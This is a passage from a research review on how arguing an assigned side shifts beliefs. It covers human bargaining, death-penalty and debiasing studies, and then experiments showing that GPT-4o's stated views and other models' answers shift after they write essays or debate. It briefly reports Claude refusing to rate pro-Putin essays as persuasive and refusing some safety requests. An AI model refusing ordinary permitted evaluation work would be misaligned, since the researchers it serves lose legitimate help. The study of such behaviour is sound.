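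In later experiments, pairs of participants played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, and each guessed what a judge who had read the same pages awarded. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the judge's award applied, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. Participants earned money or course credit for a guess close to the judge's award, so both had good reason to be accurate. Across these experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

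In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the 27 pages of evidence and others afterwards. Those who knew beforehand disagreed much more about what the judge would award and what would be fair. Both groups read the same evidence and bargained in the same roles, so wanting to win cannot explain the difference. It must come largely from how people read when they already have a side. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein therefore attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

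Designers of an AI debate can choose whether a debater sees the material before or after it learns its side. A debater that learns its side along with the question is in the same position as the bargainers who knew their role from the start. If models read evidence even somewhat like those people did, it would be safer to ask for a model's view of the material before telling it which answer to defend.

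### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias with a single instruction. They gave the accident case to 98 business students in 49 pairs. After reading the case in their roles, half the pairs read a short warning that people in a dispute often overlook the weak points of their own case and are then surprised by the judge's decision. These students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before making their predictions.

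| | No instruction | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Reached a settlement | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The average gap between plaintiffs and defendants shrank by more than three quarters, and all but one of the pairs settled. Few remedies in this literature work as well. In earlier research, Babcock and Loewenstein had only told people about the bias, which changed neither their predictions nor their settlements. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, assigned law students a side in a classroom exercise and found that their predictions leaned towards that side within 40 minutes. Telling them that a prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy also made no difference.

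With only 23 pairs, the remaining gap of $4,676 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$7,000 to $17,000, so a good part of the bias may have survived. Babcock and colleagues also warned students that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect, so students could have corrected their predictions in the right direction without thinking about any weakness. The study did not test this warning without the list.

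Their figures also suggest that listing weaknesses affected which side expected the higher award more than how far apart the two predictions were. The standard errors imply that the gap between a plaintiff's prediction and a defendant's varied more from pair to pair after the instruction, with a standard deviation of about $29,000 compared with $20,000. The typical (root-mean-square) gap, which reflects both the average and the spread, was roughly $30,000 in both conditions. After listing weaknesses, though, the defendant often expected the higher award, and such a pair can settle easily. This helps a court that wants fewer trials, but Babcock and colleagues do not report whether the students' predictions came any closer to the $30,560 that the judge had awarded.

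After an hour of hearing opponents argue hard for the other side, the debaters leaned towards their own side about as much as before, whereas the bargainers lost most of their lean towards their own sides after spending a few minutes writing down the problems with their own case. Hearing objections may well have a different effect from producing them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

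### Why the effect was smaller at the tournaments

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect was about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. These are the figures they give for the bargaining experiments and for the tournaments before the debate:

| Setting | Groups compared | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bargaining, 1992 | Union and management | Fair wage | 0.78 |
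| Accident case, 1993 | Plaintiff and defendant | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | | Judge's award | 0.83 |
| Accident case, 1995 | Role known before or after reading | Gap over fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | | Gap over judge's award | 0.93 |
| Replication of the 1995 experiment, 2019 | Role known before or after reading | Gap over fair settlement | 0.65 |
| | | Gap over judge's award | 0.39 |
| Debating tournaments | Proposition and opposition | Factual beliefs | 0.26 |
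| | | Confidence | 0.23 |
| | | Donations | 0.05 |

Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner's replication found effects about half as large as the original on average. Schwardmann and colleagues know of no other exact replication of any of these studies. The result suggests that the other laboratory figures are also too high, and those from the older dissonance studies probably are too.

The figure of a fifth also depends on which results go into the two averages. The laboratory average includes experiments on sellers of financial advice and on people who try to convince others that they did well on a test, with effects from 0.11 to 1.52. The tournament average includes donations as well as two measures of belief. The belief measures alone average about 0.25, nearly half of the replication's average of 0.52.

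Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. The bargainers predicted what they were arguing about, whereas the debaters mostly guessed at facts only loosely related to the motion. The bargainers also read 27 pages of evidence that they could interpret in their own favour, while the debaters read nothing. Schwardmann and colleagues add that laboratory researchers can pick topics that leave a lot of room for bias, while tournament organisers chose motions for their own reasons. The smaller effect therefore need not mean that skilled debaters resist the bias, and the undiminished lean in their confidence suggests that they don't.

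### Lawyers who have not yet argued

Lawyers learn that they can represent a client without coming to believe in the client's case. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested this in ten experiments, eight with members of the public and two with practising lawyers.

In the first experiment, nearly 400 people read about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some learned that he had given the money to a children's hospital and that hackers had altered the records. Others learned that he was guilty. A random draw made each participant his prosecutor or defence attorney in a game, with a $10 bonus for the five best players in each role. Players pressed the space bar as fast as they could to remove the word "guilty" or "innocent" from under his photograph, and they made no arguments.

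Participants also read about ten other things Harrison had once done, five of them good and five bad, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs or stealing an unlocked bike. For each they rated how far he had been true to the deepest, most essential part of himself. Subtracting the average for the bad actions from the average for the good ones gives a measure of how good a person they thought he was underneath:

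| | On his side | Against him | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, told whether he was guilty | 2.38 | −0.59 | 2.97 |
| Public, told that guilt was 60% likely | 1.46 | −0.37 | 1.83 |
| Lawyers, a dispute over trade secrets | 1.00 | −0.47 | 1.47 |

Defenders thought Harrison was good at heart, while prosecutors thought he was slightly bad. In the first experiment, the side people were assigned affected their opinion of him about twice as much as learning that he was guilty (2.97 points compared with 1.45).

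In the lawyers' version, a chemical company was suing Harrison, a former employee, for publishing its trade secrets. About 200 lawyers each imagined that either Harrison or the company had hired them, and wrote a few lines about what they would find fulfilling in the work. The gap between the two sides' ratings was almost as large as it had been among the public when guilt was uncertain. The two groups judged different cases, so the comparison is loose, but legal training clearly had not removed the bias.

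Melnikoff and Strohminger also tested whether just reading about a role is enough. In one experiment, some people expected to play Harrison's defence attorney, while others only had to learn the rules of that role. Those who expected to play the attorney attributed 52% of Harrison's good actions and 58% of his bad ones to his true self, compared with 42% and 70% among those who only learned the rules. Expecting to defend Harrison made people judge him more favourably.

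Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants were going to write an advertisement either for a political candidate, as the campaign manager, or against the candidate, as a rival, with $5 at stake. Before writing, they could reward the candidate up to five cents for each honest answer in an unrelated quiz and fine the candidate up to five cents for each dishonest one. Campaign managers gave an average of 4.3 cents for honesty and took 3.0 for dishonesty, while rivals gave 3.6 and took 4.2. However, rivals may simply have disliked the candidate, to whom they could lose $5, so this result doesn't separate the effect of advocacy from that of competition.

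Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and that people cannot control it. The ratings of Harrison's true self are not ideal evidence for this, because nobody can say what the right answer is, so participants who wanted to be accurate could not tell if they had gone wrong. The researchers also asked about guilt and punishment, where accuracy means more, and report that people's roles affected those judgements too. According to Melnikoff's *Reporting Summary* (2020) for the journal, they excluded 16% of respondents for failing attention checks. Many of the checks tested whether people remembered their role, so those who remained had it most firmly in mind.

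The timing of the ratings makes these experiments useful. In the campaign experiment and the first one with lawyers, participants gave their ratings before they had argued anything, so they had done nothing that could cause dissonance or from which they could infer an attitude. They had not built a case either, so their shift is not self-persuasion in the sense used here. They may have begun to think of arguments for their side, as in biased argument search, or they may simply have started to want Harrison to win or lose.

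The debaters partly fit this explanation. Their factual beliefs had shifted before they spoke, the number of arguments they found explains little of that shift, and an hour of arguing produced no detectable further change. But Janis and King's improvisers shifted more than people who read out a speech for the same side, so composing a case can have an effect of its own. Separating the effect of being assigned a side from the effect of preparing a case would take an experiment that assigns everyone a side and measures their beliefs when they learn it and again after they prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues came close, but their first survey after the draw came after the 15 minutes of preparation.

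## Considering the opposing case without having to defend it

Evaluators consider the opposing case without having to argue for it. They can weigh its evidence, list reasons they might be wrong, or imagine what an opponent would say, and they are free to reject all of it. Psychologists have mostly studied these exercises as ways to make people judge evidence more fairly.

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

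In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong opinions, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study used murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

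Students first saw only a study's result. They then read about its method, its critics' objections and its authors' reply, and rated the study on scales from −8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints one of these descriptions, updated for a later experiment. In it, researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find that in eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had more murders. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, so the researchers compare ten more and find the same result in seven.

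The Stanford students' average ratings were:

| | Students for the death penalty | Students against it |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both sides preferred the study that supported their view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence that suits one's view and finding fault with equally good evidence that doesn't. The opponents didn't find either study very impressive, but they were far more critical of the one they disagreed with.

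Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute those arguments, and judged them weaker.

A gap in ratings doesn't prove that anyone was unfair, however. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that half of all such studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. She then expects a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If a study does find it, the probability that the study is sound is

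$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.60$$

For a study that finds no deterrence, the same calculation gives 0.34. She rates one study well above the other without making a mistake. Her belief in deterrence rises to 90% after the first study and falls back to 80% after the second. A sceptic who starts at 20% goes to 37% and back to 20%. So the two can disagree sharply about the studies without moving further apart on the death penalty. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that the two camps could even move further apart while reading the evidence without bias.

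### Reported change and measured change

The Stanford students also reported how each study had changed their opinions. After seeing only the results, both camps moved in the same direction, as the reader and the sceptic do in the example. The deterrence result moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards the death penalty. But after reading the details and criticisms, opponents said the same study had moved them 0.9 points against the death penalty. By the end, supporters reported having become 1.5 points more favourable and opponents 1.7 points less. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

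People who say their opinion has changed may still give the same answer to the original question. For example, someone who has just criticized the other side's study may only feel surer of their original answer. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found strong biased assimilation across four studies, and polarization in the changes people reported on capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found polarization by comparing people's answers before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), however, call polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*.

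Comparing answers before and after could hide real polarization, though, for either of two reasons. People chosen for their extreme answers have little room to become more extreme. Some of them will also have given a more extreme answer than usual by chance, so their second answer will tend to be milder.

Guess and Coppock avoided this problem by assigning the evidence at random. In 2014 they ran the procedure online with nearly 700 people and varied whether each of the two studies found deterrence, found none or was inconclusive. The 118 people who read one study on each side repeated the 1979 experiment exactly. Their ratings were as lopsided as the Stanford students', and they reported larger changes (2.6 points for supporters and −3.1 for opponents).

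Comparing the randomly assigned groups, however, showed that among people with moderate opinions, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. Neither liberals nor conservatives shifted their beliefs in the opposite direction when they saw evidence they disliked. Opinions on the death penalty itself hardly changed. Similarly, the tournament debaters' factual beliefs shifted more clearly than their donations.

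They found the same in an experiment on the minimum wage. Videos arguing for an increase raised the wage that Democrats wanted by $1.51 and the wage that Republicans wanted by $0.80, while videos arguing against an increase lowered those wages by $1.38 and $1.05. People can apparently think poorly of an argument and still be slightly persuaded by it.

### Trying to be fair, and imagining the opposite result

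In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two instructions on people about to read the death penalty studies. One asked them to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The other asked them to check at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had supported the other side.

The appeal to fairness made little difference, and people who received it still favoured the study they agreed with. People who imagined the opposite result rated the two studies about equally and did not report their views moving further apart. In a second experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality. The usual mistake is to ask only questions that would confirm the impression, such as asking a suspected extravert about parties. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying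 to be fair.

Asking people to be fair made the researchers' aim more obvious than asking them to imagine the opposite result, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why the second instruction worked better. More likely, people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be unbiased gives them nothing to do differently, whereas imagining the opposite result gives them a specific check to carry out. Similarly, listing weaknesses helped Babcock and colleagues' bargainers, but hearing about the bias did not.

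The instruction could also make readers overcorrect. The reader in the example above had good reason to rate the two studies differently, and someone who sets aside everything they know about a subject will trust some bad studies. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested whether the two camps' ratings came closer together, not whether they became more accurate.

Lord, Lepper and Preston had only 150 participants across both experiments, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer got similar results with a different bias, anchoring. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards a figure that someone happens to mention. The figure had less effect on experts who listed arguments against it.

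### Why ten reasons can be worse than two

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that more reasons for the other side helped less than a few did. The study was about hindsight bias, people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think that they could have predicted it.

Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. Finally, the students estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed to them if they had not known the result. In the second experiment, with 79 students, the average estimates were:

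| | Chance of the winner's victory |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48% |
| Told who won, no list | 58% |
| Told who won, listed two ways | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for ten ways | 68% |

(Students who did not know the result estimated one side's chances, with about half of them judging each side.)

Listing two ways lowered the estimate by only four points, which could be chance. Trying to list ten raised it by ten points. The first experiment, with 56 students, found a similar pattern. Students put the winner's chances at 55% when asked for two ways and 76% when asked for ten.

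Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students who had to find ten ways found fewer than nine on average, and rated the task as much more difficult. They seem to have concluded that there could not be many other outcomes if they were so hard to think of. In an earlier experiment by Schwarz and others, people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, unless they could blame the difficulty on background music.

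Another possible explanation is that the last few reasons were weak and made the whole list less convincing. A follow-up by Sanna and Schwarz, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), counts against this. Students listed four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing twelve again increased hindsight bias, but not when students attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. Their reasons were presumably no stronger in that case, so the effect probably depended on how they interpreted the difficulty.

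The original experiments had only about 20 students in each group, and the follow-up shares two authors with them. Few of the students probably had strong feelings about the Gurkha war, so the experiments don't show that listing ten objections to a firm conviction would strengthen it. If the explanation is right, there is little reason to expect the same effect in a language model, which can produce ten objections about as easily as two.

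### Imagining the opponent

In 2019 Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker tested whether it helps to imagine the person who holds the opposing view. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone’s Mind* (2019) describes how they recruited 484 politically active Reddit users and told them they would debate universal health care with a 22-year-old man from Ohio. The man was fictional, and his politics were the opposite of theirs. One group thought of reasons someone might take the other side. The other group first pictured this man's life and feelings, then thought of reasons he might hold his view.

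People who only thought of reasons moved an average of 1.52 points towards the other side on a 100-point scale. Those who also imagined the man moved 0.39 points. In a later experiment on universal basic income, which had about 1,200 participants and didn't mention a debate, the averages were 5.51 and 1.72 points.

The researchers' explanation is that people who imagine an opponent write arguments that appeal to the opponent's values instead of their own. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs*, Catapano says people are "actually quite good" at this, so poor arguments are not the problem. In the first experiment, people who had imagined an opponent said their arguments fitted their own values slightly less well (3.27 versus 3.53 on a seven-point scale).

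That difference is small, but the basic income experiment tested the explanation more directly. Some people imagined someone who shared their politics but disagreed with them about basic income, and they changed their minds more than the people who only thought of reasons. Rucker says he and his colleagues don't know exactly why, but suggests that people may dislike disagreeing with their own side.

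The three researchers preregistered their experiments and replicated the first one with 998 people, which makes this some of the better evidence on the subject. Imagining an opponent reduced the shift but did not reverse it. The comparison group also had to think of reasons, so the experiments can't show how much the reasons themselves changed anyone's mind. In a separate survey experiment with 2,014 people in the UK, exposure to an opposing view shifted opinions even when participants didn't try to imagine how the people who held it felt.

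### Debates in the classroom

Coming up with reasons for the other side is close to arguing for it. In 1999 the psychologists Budesheim and Lundquist held debates in three university courses and randomly assigned students to argue for or against their own opinion. Students who argued against their own opinion showed less biased assimilation than those who argued for it.

Arguing for their own side makes people more one-sided, perhaps partly because they repeat their opinions. Brauer and colleagues (1995) varied how often members of a discussion group talked about an issue and found that people became more extreme when they expressed their opinion repeatedly. The effect was stronger in groups whose members took up each other's arguments.

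The audience at a debate hears both cases without having to make either, much like Guess and Coppock's participants, whose views moved towards whichever evidence they saw. If audiences respond in the same way, an evenly matched debate should leave their average opinion roughly where it was.

In an environmental science course, 132 students each drew a side on one of six controversial issues, regardless of their opinions. They researched both sides and prepared arguments and rebuttals for each, but argued only one in class. Beforehand, 41% agreed with their assigned side, and a week after the debates, 77% did.

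All of these students had considered the opposing case in some detail, so doing that can't by itself explain why they moved towards the side they had drawn. They may have read with that side in mind, like the bargainers who knew their role before they saw the evidence. Some may also have wanted their answers to match their classwork. The shift looks much larger than the one at the debating tournaments, although the two were measured differently.

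### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured plan whatever their own view, to make the others reconsider. But in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. People came up with more and better solutions to a problem when they faced the sincere dissenter than when they faced any of the devil's advocates.

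One of those devil's advocates believed the assigned position and still did worse than the dissenter, so insincerity can't be the whole explanation. People may take an argument less seriously when they know someone was told to make it, or they may respect a dissenter for speaking up without being asked.

Nemeth has since argued more generally that playing devil's advocate doesn't work, including in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* in Behavioral Scientist. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports a more favourable result. In its experiment, groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. A devil's advocate made them less likely to keep putting money into a losing choice if the members had started out with different preferences. Assigned dissent may therefore help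 groups that already disagree, even if it does little for others.

### What arguing adds

When people evaluate an opposing case, the way their beliefs shift depends on what the case contains. Guess and Coppock's participants moved one way after a study that found deterrence and the other way after a study that found none. Advocates, by contrast, shift towards the side they were assigned, as the environmental science students and Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters did. If the evidence is good, evaluating it should therefore bring people closer to the truth on average, whereas arguing for a randomly assigned side should not.

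An advocate also has to keep looking for ways to strengthen the opposing case, whereas an evaluator can decide that it is weak and say so. Catapano and colleagues' participants were between the two, because they built a case for the other side but did not have to win with it. Their views shifted only slightly, which suggests that finding a few reasons for a position does not strongly commit people to it. A proper test would randomly assign people to read, list or argue the same case.

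The evidence is strongest for evaluation. Researchers have found biased assimilation in several samples over 35 years, and Guess and Coppock's finding that people still move towards the evidence comes from large randomised experiments. The evidence that imagining the opposite result works better than trying to be fair comes from two experiments with 150 people in total. The evidence that listing ten reasons does harm comes mainly from one research group's small studies. The comparison of devil's advocates with a sincere dissenter comes from a single experiment, and the jump from 41% to 77% from a single course with no comparison group.

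## How language models' stated views shift after they argue

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model hundreds of times, with no memory carried over between runs. They can have it write an essay in one conversation, give it somebody else's essay in a second and set it an unrelated task in a third, then compare its answers. Psychologists can't do that with one student, so they compare groups of different people.

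### GPT-4o on Vladimir Putin

In October 2024, Lehr and colleagues ran an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their first study had 150 conversations. In 100 of them, they asked for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin is a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. Dissonance researchers nudge human participants in much the same way. In the other 50, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution.

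The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

They combined the four ratings into one score, where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. GPT-4o's average score was 1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after the essay on the normal distribution and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay.

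The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers took the choice away and told GPT-4o which essay it must write. The average ratings were:

| Essay | Apparent choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 1.241 | 0.846 |
| Normal distribution | 0.005 | −0.100 |
| Against Putin | −1.081 | −0.913 |

Offering the model a choice increased the effect of both kinds of essay by a little under 0.3. Compared with control groups that wrote about statistics under the same choice condition, pro-Putin essays raised ratings by 1.24 with a choice and 0.95 without one, while anti-Putin essays lowered them by 1.09 with a choice and 0.81 without one. The raw ratings make the effect of choice look uneven, with a rise of 0.40 for pro-Putin essays and a drop of only 0.17 for anti-Putin essays, because ratings were slightly higher with a choice even when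 the essay was about statistics.

About three quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice of which essay to write, and Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a context effect. Their main claim rests on the remaining quarter. They argue that if GPT-4o's stated views shift more when it chooses the essay, it must have some working equivalent of a self that did the choosing. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

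### Why the effect sizes look enormous

The standardised effects are far larger than any in the human experiments. When the model was given an apparent choice, the pro-Putin conversations differed from the anti-Putin ones by d = 4.18 and from the control conversations by d = 2.75, compared with an effect of 0.26 for the tuition essays.

Much of this contrast comes from the spread that d divides by. In the tuition experiment, the spread reflects differences between thousands of students, while for GPT-4o it reflects differences between one model's repeated answers, which are usually much alike. In a pilot study about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, GPT-4o wrote essays in his favour with apparent choice, then rated him exactly 5 out of 7 in all 15 conversations. In the ten control conversations, it always rated him exactly 4. The difference is one point, but the spread within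 each group is zero, so d can't be calculated.

Raw points give a fairer comparison. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after freely choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. If the control ratings lie roughly midway between the two, as the standardised averages suggest, each essay moved the rating by 0.75 to 1 point, or 13% to 17% of the scale's range. The tuition essays left students 0.46 points above the comparison group on a longer scale, or about 6% of its range. On this measure, GPT-4o shifted two or three times as far as the students, rather than ten times.

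The students were also firmly opposed to higher fees, whereas GPT-4o was close to neutral on Putin. In the first pilot study, its average rating of his leadership after the control essay was 3.97 on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad, so an essay on either side hardly conflicted with its stated view. The experiment therefore measures how writing a one-sided essay affects a fairly neutral model, and is weaker evidence about a debater that has a settled answer and must argue against it.

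Telling GPT-4o to ignore the essay may have helped a little. In the first pilot, which didn't include that instruction, leadership ratings after freely written positive and negative essays differed by about 3 points, twice the later figure. But the researchers also changed other parts of the prompts in the meantime, and they suspect that OpenAI changed the model too.

### An essay that somebody else wrote

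Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject the idea that sensitivity to choice rules out a context effect. GPT-4o bases everything it writes on the text in the conversation, including the researchers' request, so if its answers change after an offer of choice, that is because the text is different. Why those particular words make a difference still needs explaining, but models often react strongly to trivial changes, such as the formatting of a prompt.

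The researchers repeated the first Putin study three times, comparing conversations where GPT-4o wrote the essay with conversations where the user's message contained it. They ran the study once through the chat website, once through OpenAI's programming interface, and once by sending the whole exchange as a single block of text, with labels for who had written each part. GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of the essay every time, whoever had written it.

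Writing an essay may still shift a model's views more than reading one. Janis and King's listeners moved towards the speech they heard, but the speakers moved further. Testing whether authorship matters requires comparing the size of the shift after an essay the model wrote with the shift after the same essay from a user, but Cummins and colleagues base their argument on the fact that both produced a shift. Their experiments also didn't vary choice, so they mainly address the part of the effect that the original researchers had already partly conceded.

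Lehr and colleagues replied that they had described GPT-4o only as mimicking dissonance, and had said explicitly that their results are not a sign of sentience. They also offered new data that they say invalidate the evidence from the three repeats. If they are right, authorship may affect GPT-4o's stated views after all. But the choice effect would still need a separate defence, because the two sets of prompts differed in more than choice.

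### "I insist"

When the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice, they mentioned both kinds of essay, explained that they already had some on one side, and asked for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". When they offered no choice, they told GPT-4o that it "must" write a pro-Putin essay and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The prompts therefore also differed in politeness, in whether they gave a reason, and in how often they named the requested side. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings.

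The third pilot shows how easily a small difference can change the ratings. GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution in both control groups, but rated Putin's leadership style 2.52 after the choice wording and 2.94 after the other (d = 0.68). The researchers had left ChatGPT's memory feature on, which saves notes for use in later conversations. ChatGPT had saved a note in every conversation in one control group and in none in the other, and the researchers think saving the notes somehow changed the ratings.

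The effect of choice was also inconsistent in the other pilots. In the first, anti-Putin essays led to lower ratings when GPT-4o had a choice (2.10 compared with 2.88), but choice made no clear difference to ratings after pro-Putin essays. A small pilot about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping found no clear effect of choice for either type of essay. The researchers then added a step in which they asked GPT-4o to agree that it had just freely chosen to write, for example, a highly positive essay about Xi. With this step, choice affected ratings after both positive and negative essays. In the El-Sisi pilot, which also included the step, choice affected ratings only after positive essays. Harvard cites the replications with Xi and El-Sisi as confirmation. The pilots do confirm that GPT-4o's ratings follow the essay, but their results on choice are less consistent.

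Lehr and colleagues preregistered the 900-conversation study and matched its prompts more closely, so the difference between those prompts' effects is probably real. But running 150 conversations with one prompt gives a precise estimate only of that prompt's effect, and little evidence about other ways of offering the same choice. To learn about those, researchers would need to test many differently worded prompts of each kind, including polite orders and brusque offers of a choice.

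One alternative explanation is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice. To check this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and two other qualities. Allowing for these ratings hardly changed the estimated effect of choice (0.53 instead of 0.56 for the gap between the two kinds of essay). The freely chosen anti-Putin essays were slightly milder than the ordered ones, yet GPT-4o gave Putin lower ratings after writing them. The check is weakest on persuasiveness, because Claude refused in an early test to call positive essays about Putin persuasive. The researchers instead asked it how satisfying someone who already agreed would find the essays.

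A simpler explanation works even if the essays were equally good. Someone who writes in favour of Putin by choice is more likely to admire him than someone who writes under orders. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people's choices reflect their opinions, so a model that keeps its answers consistent with the earlier conversation would rate Putin higher after a free choice. On this account, GPT-4o treats the essay's writer as a character and infers that character's probable opinions, much as Bem's outsiders inferred those of the Stanford students.

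The 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice in people, so GPT-4o may have learned what people expect choice to do, or what psychology textbooks say it does, rather than how people behave.

Researchers can run a better test on a model than on people. They could place the same finished essay after the choice prompt in one conversation and after the order in another, then ask for the ratings. Any difference in the ratings would have to come from the prompt. They could then vary the politeness, the reason and the offer of a choice one at a time.

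### Models that argue with an opponent

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other, whereas GPT-4o wrote its essays alone. They compared the models' answers before and after debating 30 requests that raise safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas. They picked questions on which the two models disagreed and ran each debate three times. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let street artists perform in a public square with loudspeakers and projections, even though a backlog has delayed two of their permits.

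Each model first chose one of two opposing answers to a question. The researchers then told each model that the other held the opposite view and that it could try to change the other's mind. After ten rounds, each model answered the question again. Because the models defended their own answers, this is not counterattitudinal advocacy.

The researchers measured three things after the debate:

| | Changed its answer | Average move away from its first view (points out of 100) | Changed its behaviour |
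|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% |

The models had only two answers to choose from, so a model that changed its answer adopted its opponent's. GPT-5 did this more than half the time, after arguing for its first answer for ten rounds. If self-persuasion had been the strongest influence, the debate should have made GPT-5 keep its first answer.

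The models faced different opponents, so the table can't show which of them changes its answers most easily. GPT-5 debated Claude Sonnet 4, while the other two, whose parameters are public, debated each other on a separate set of dilemmas. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety requests, which tended to convince the other model that the request might be harmful. GPT-5 may therefore have changed its answer partly because its opponent was cautious, and that change could well be an improvement when the request is dangerous.

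To test behaviour, the researchers put the model in a situation where it had to act. In the street artists case, it played the city official and decided what to do. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two original answers the decision matched. Claude's decisions changed more often than its stated answers, so a model that repeats its old opinion may still act differently.

This measure is rough, though, because the official could let the performance go ahead, scale it down or stop it, but GPT-5-mini had to choose between two labels. In the researchers' example, the decision allowed the performance under many conditions, including a noise limit and a fixed angle for the projectors, and GPT-5-mini counted it as support for the artists. With compromises like this, a small change in the conditions could flip the label even if the tested model's view had hardly changed.

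### Working out the agreement score

The middle column of the table comes from a scale of agreement. A model answers from 0, which means full agreement with the opposing statement, to 100, which means full agreement with the supporting one. If $y_{\text{init}}$ is its answer before the debate and $y_{\text{post}}$ its answer afterwards, the score is

$$s\,(y_{\text{post}} - y_{\text{init}})$$

where s is +1 if the first answer was below 50 and −1 if it was above 50. A positive score means that the model moved away from its original side.

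Suppose a model starts at 80, in favour of letting the artists perform, and ends at 45. The change is −35 and s is −1, so the score is +35. On another dilemma, it starts at 20 and ends at 10. The change is −10 and s is +1, so the score is −10, because the model has become more sure of its first view. The average over the two dilemmas is +12.5. A model that goes from 80 to 60 scores +20, though it probably still picks the same answer when given only two options.

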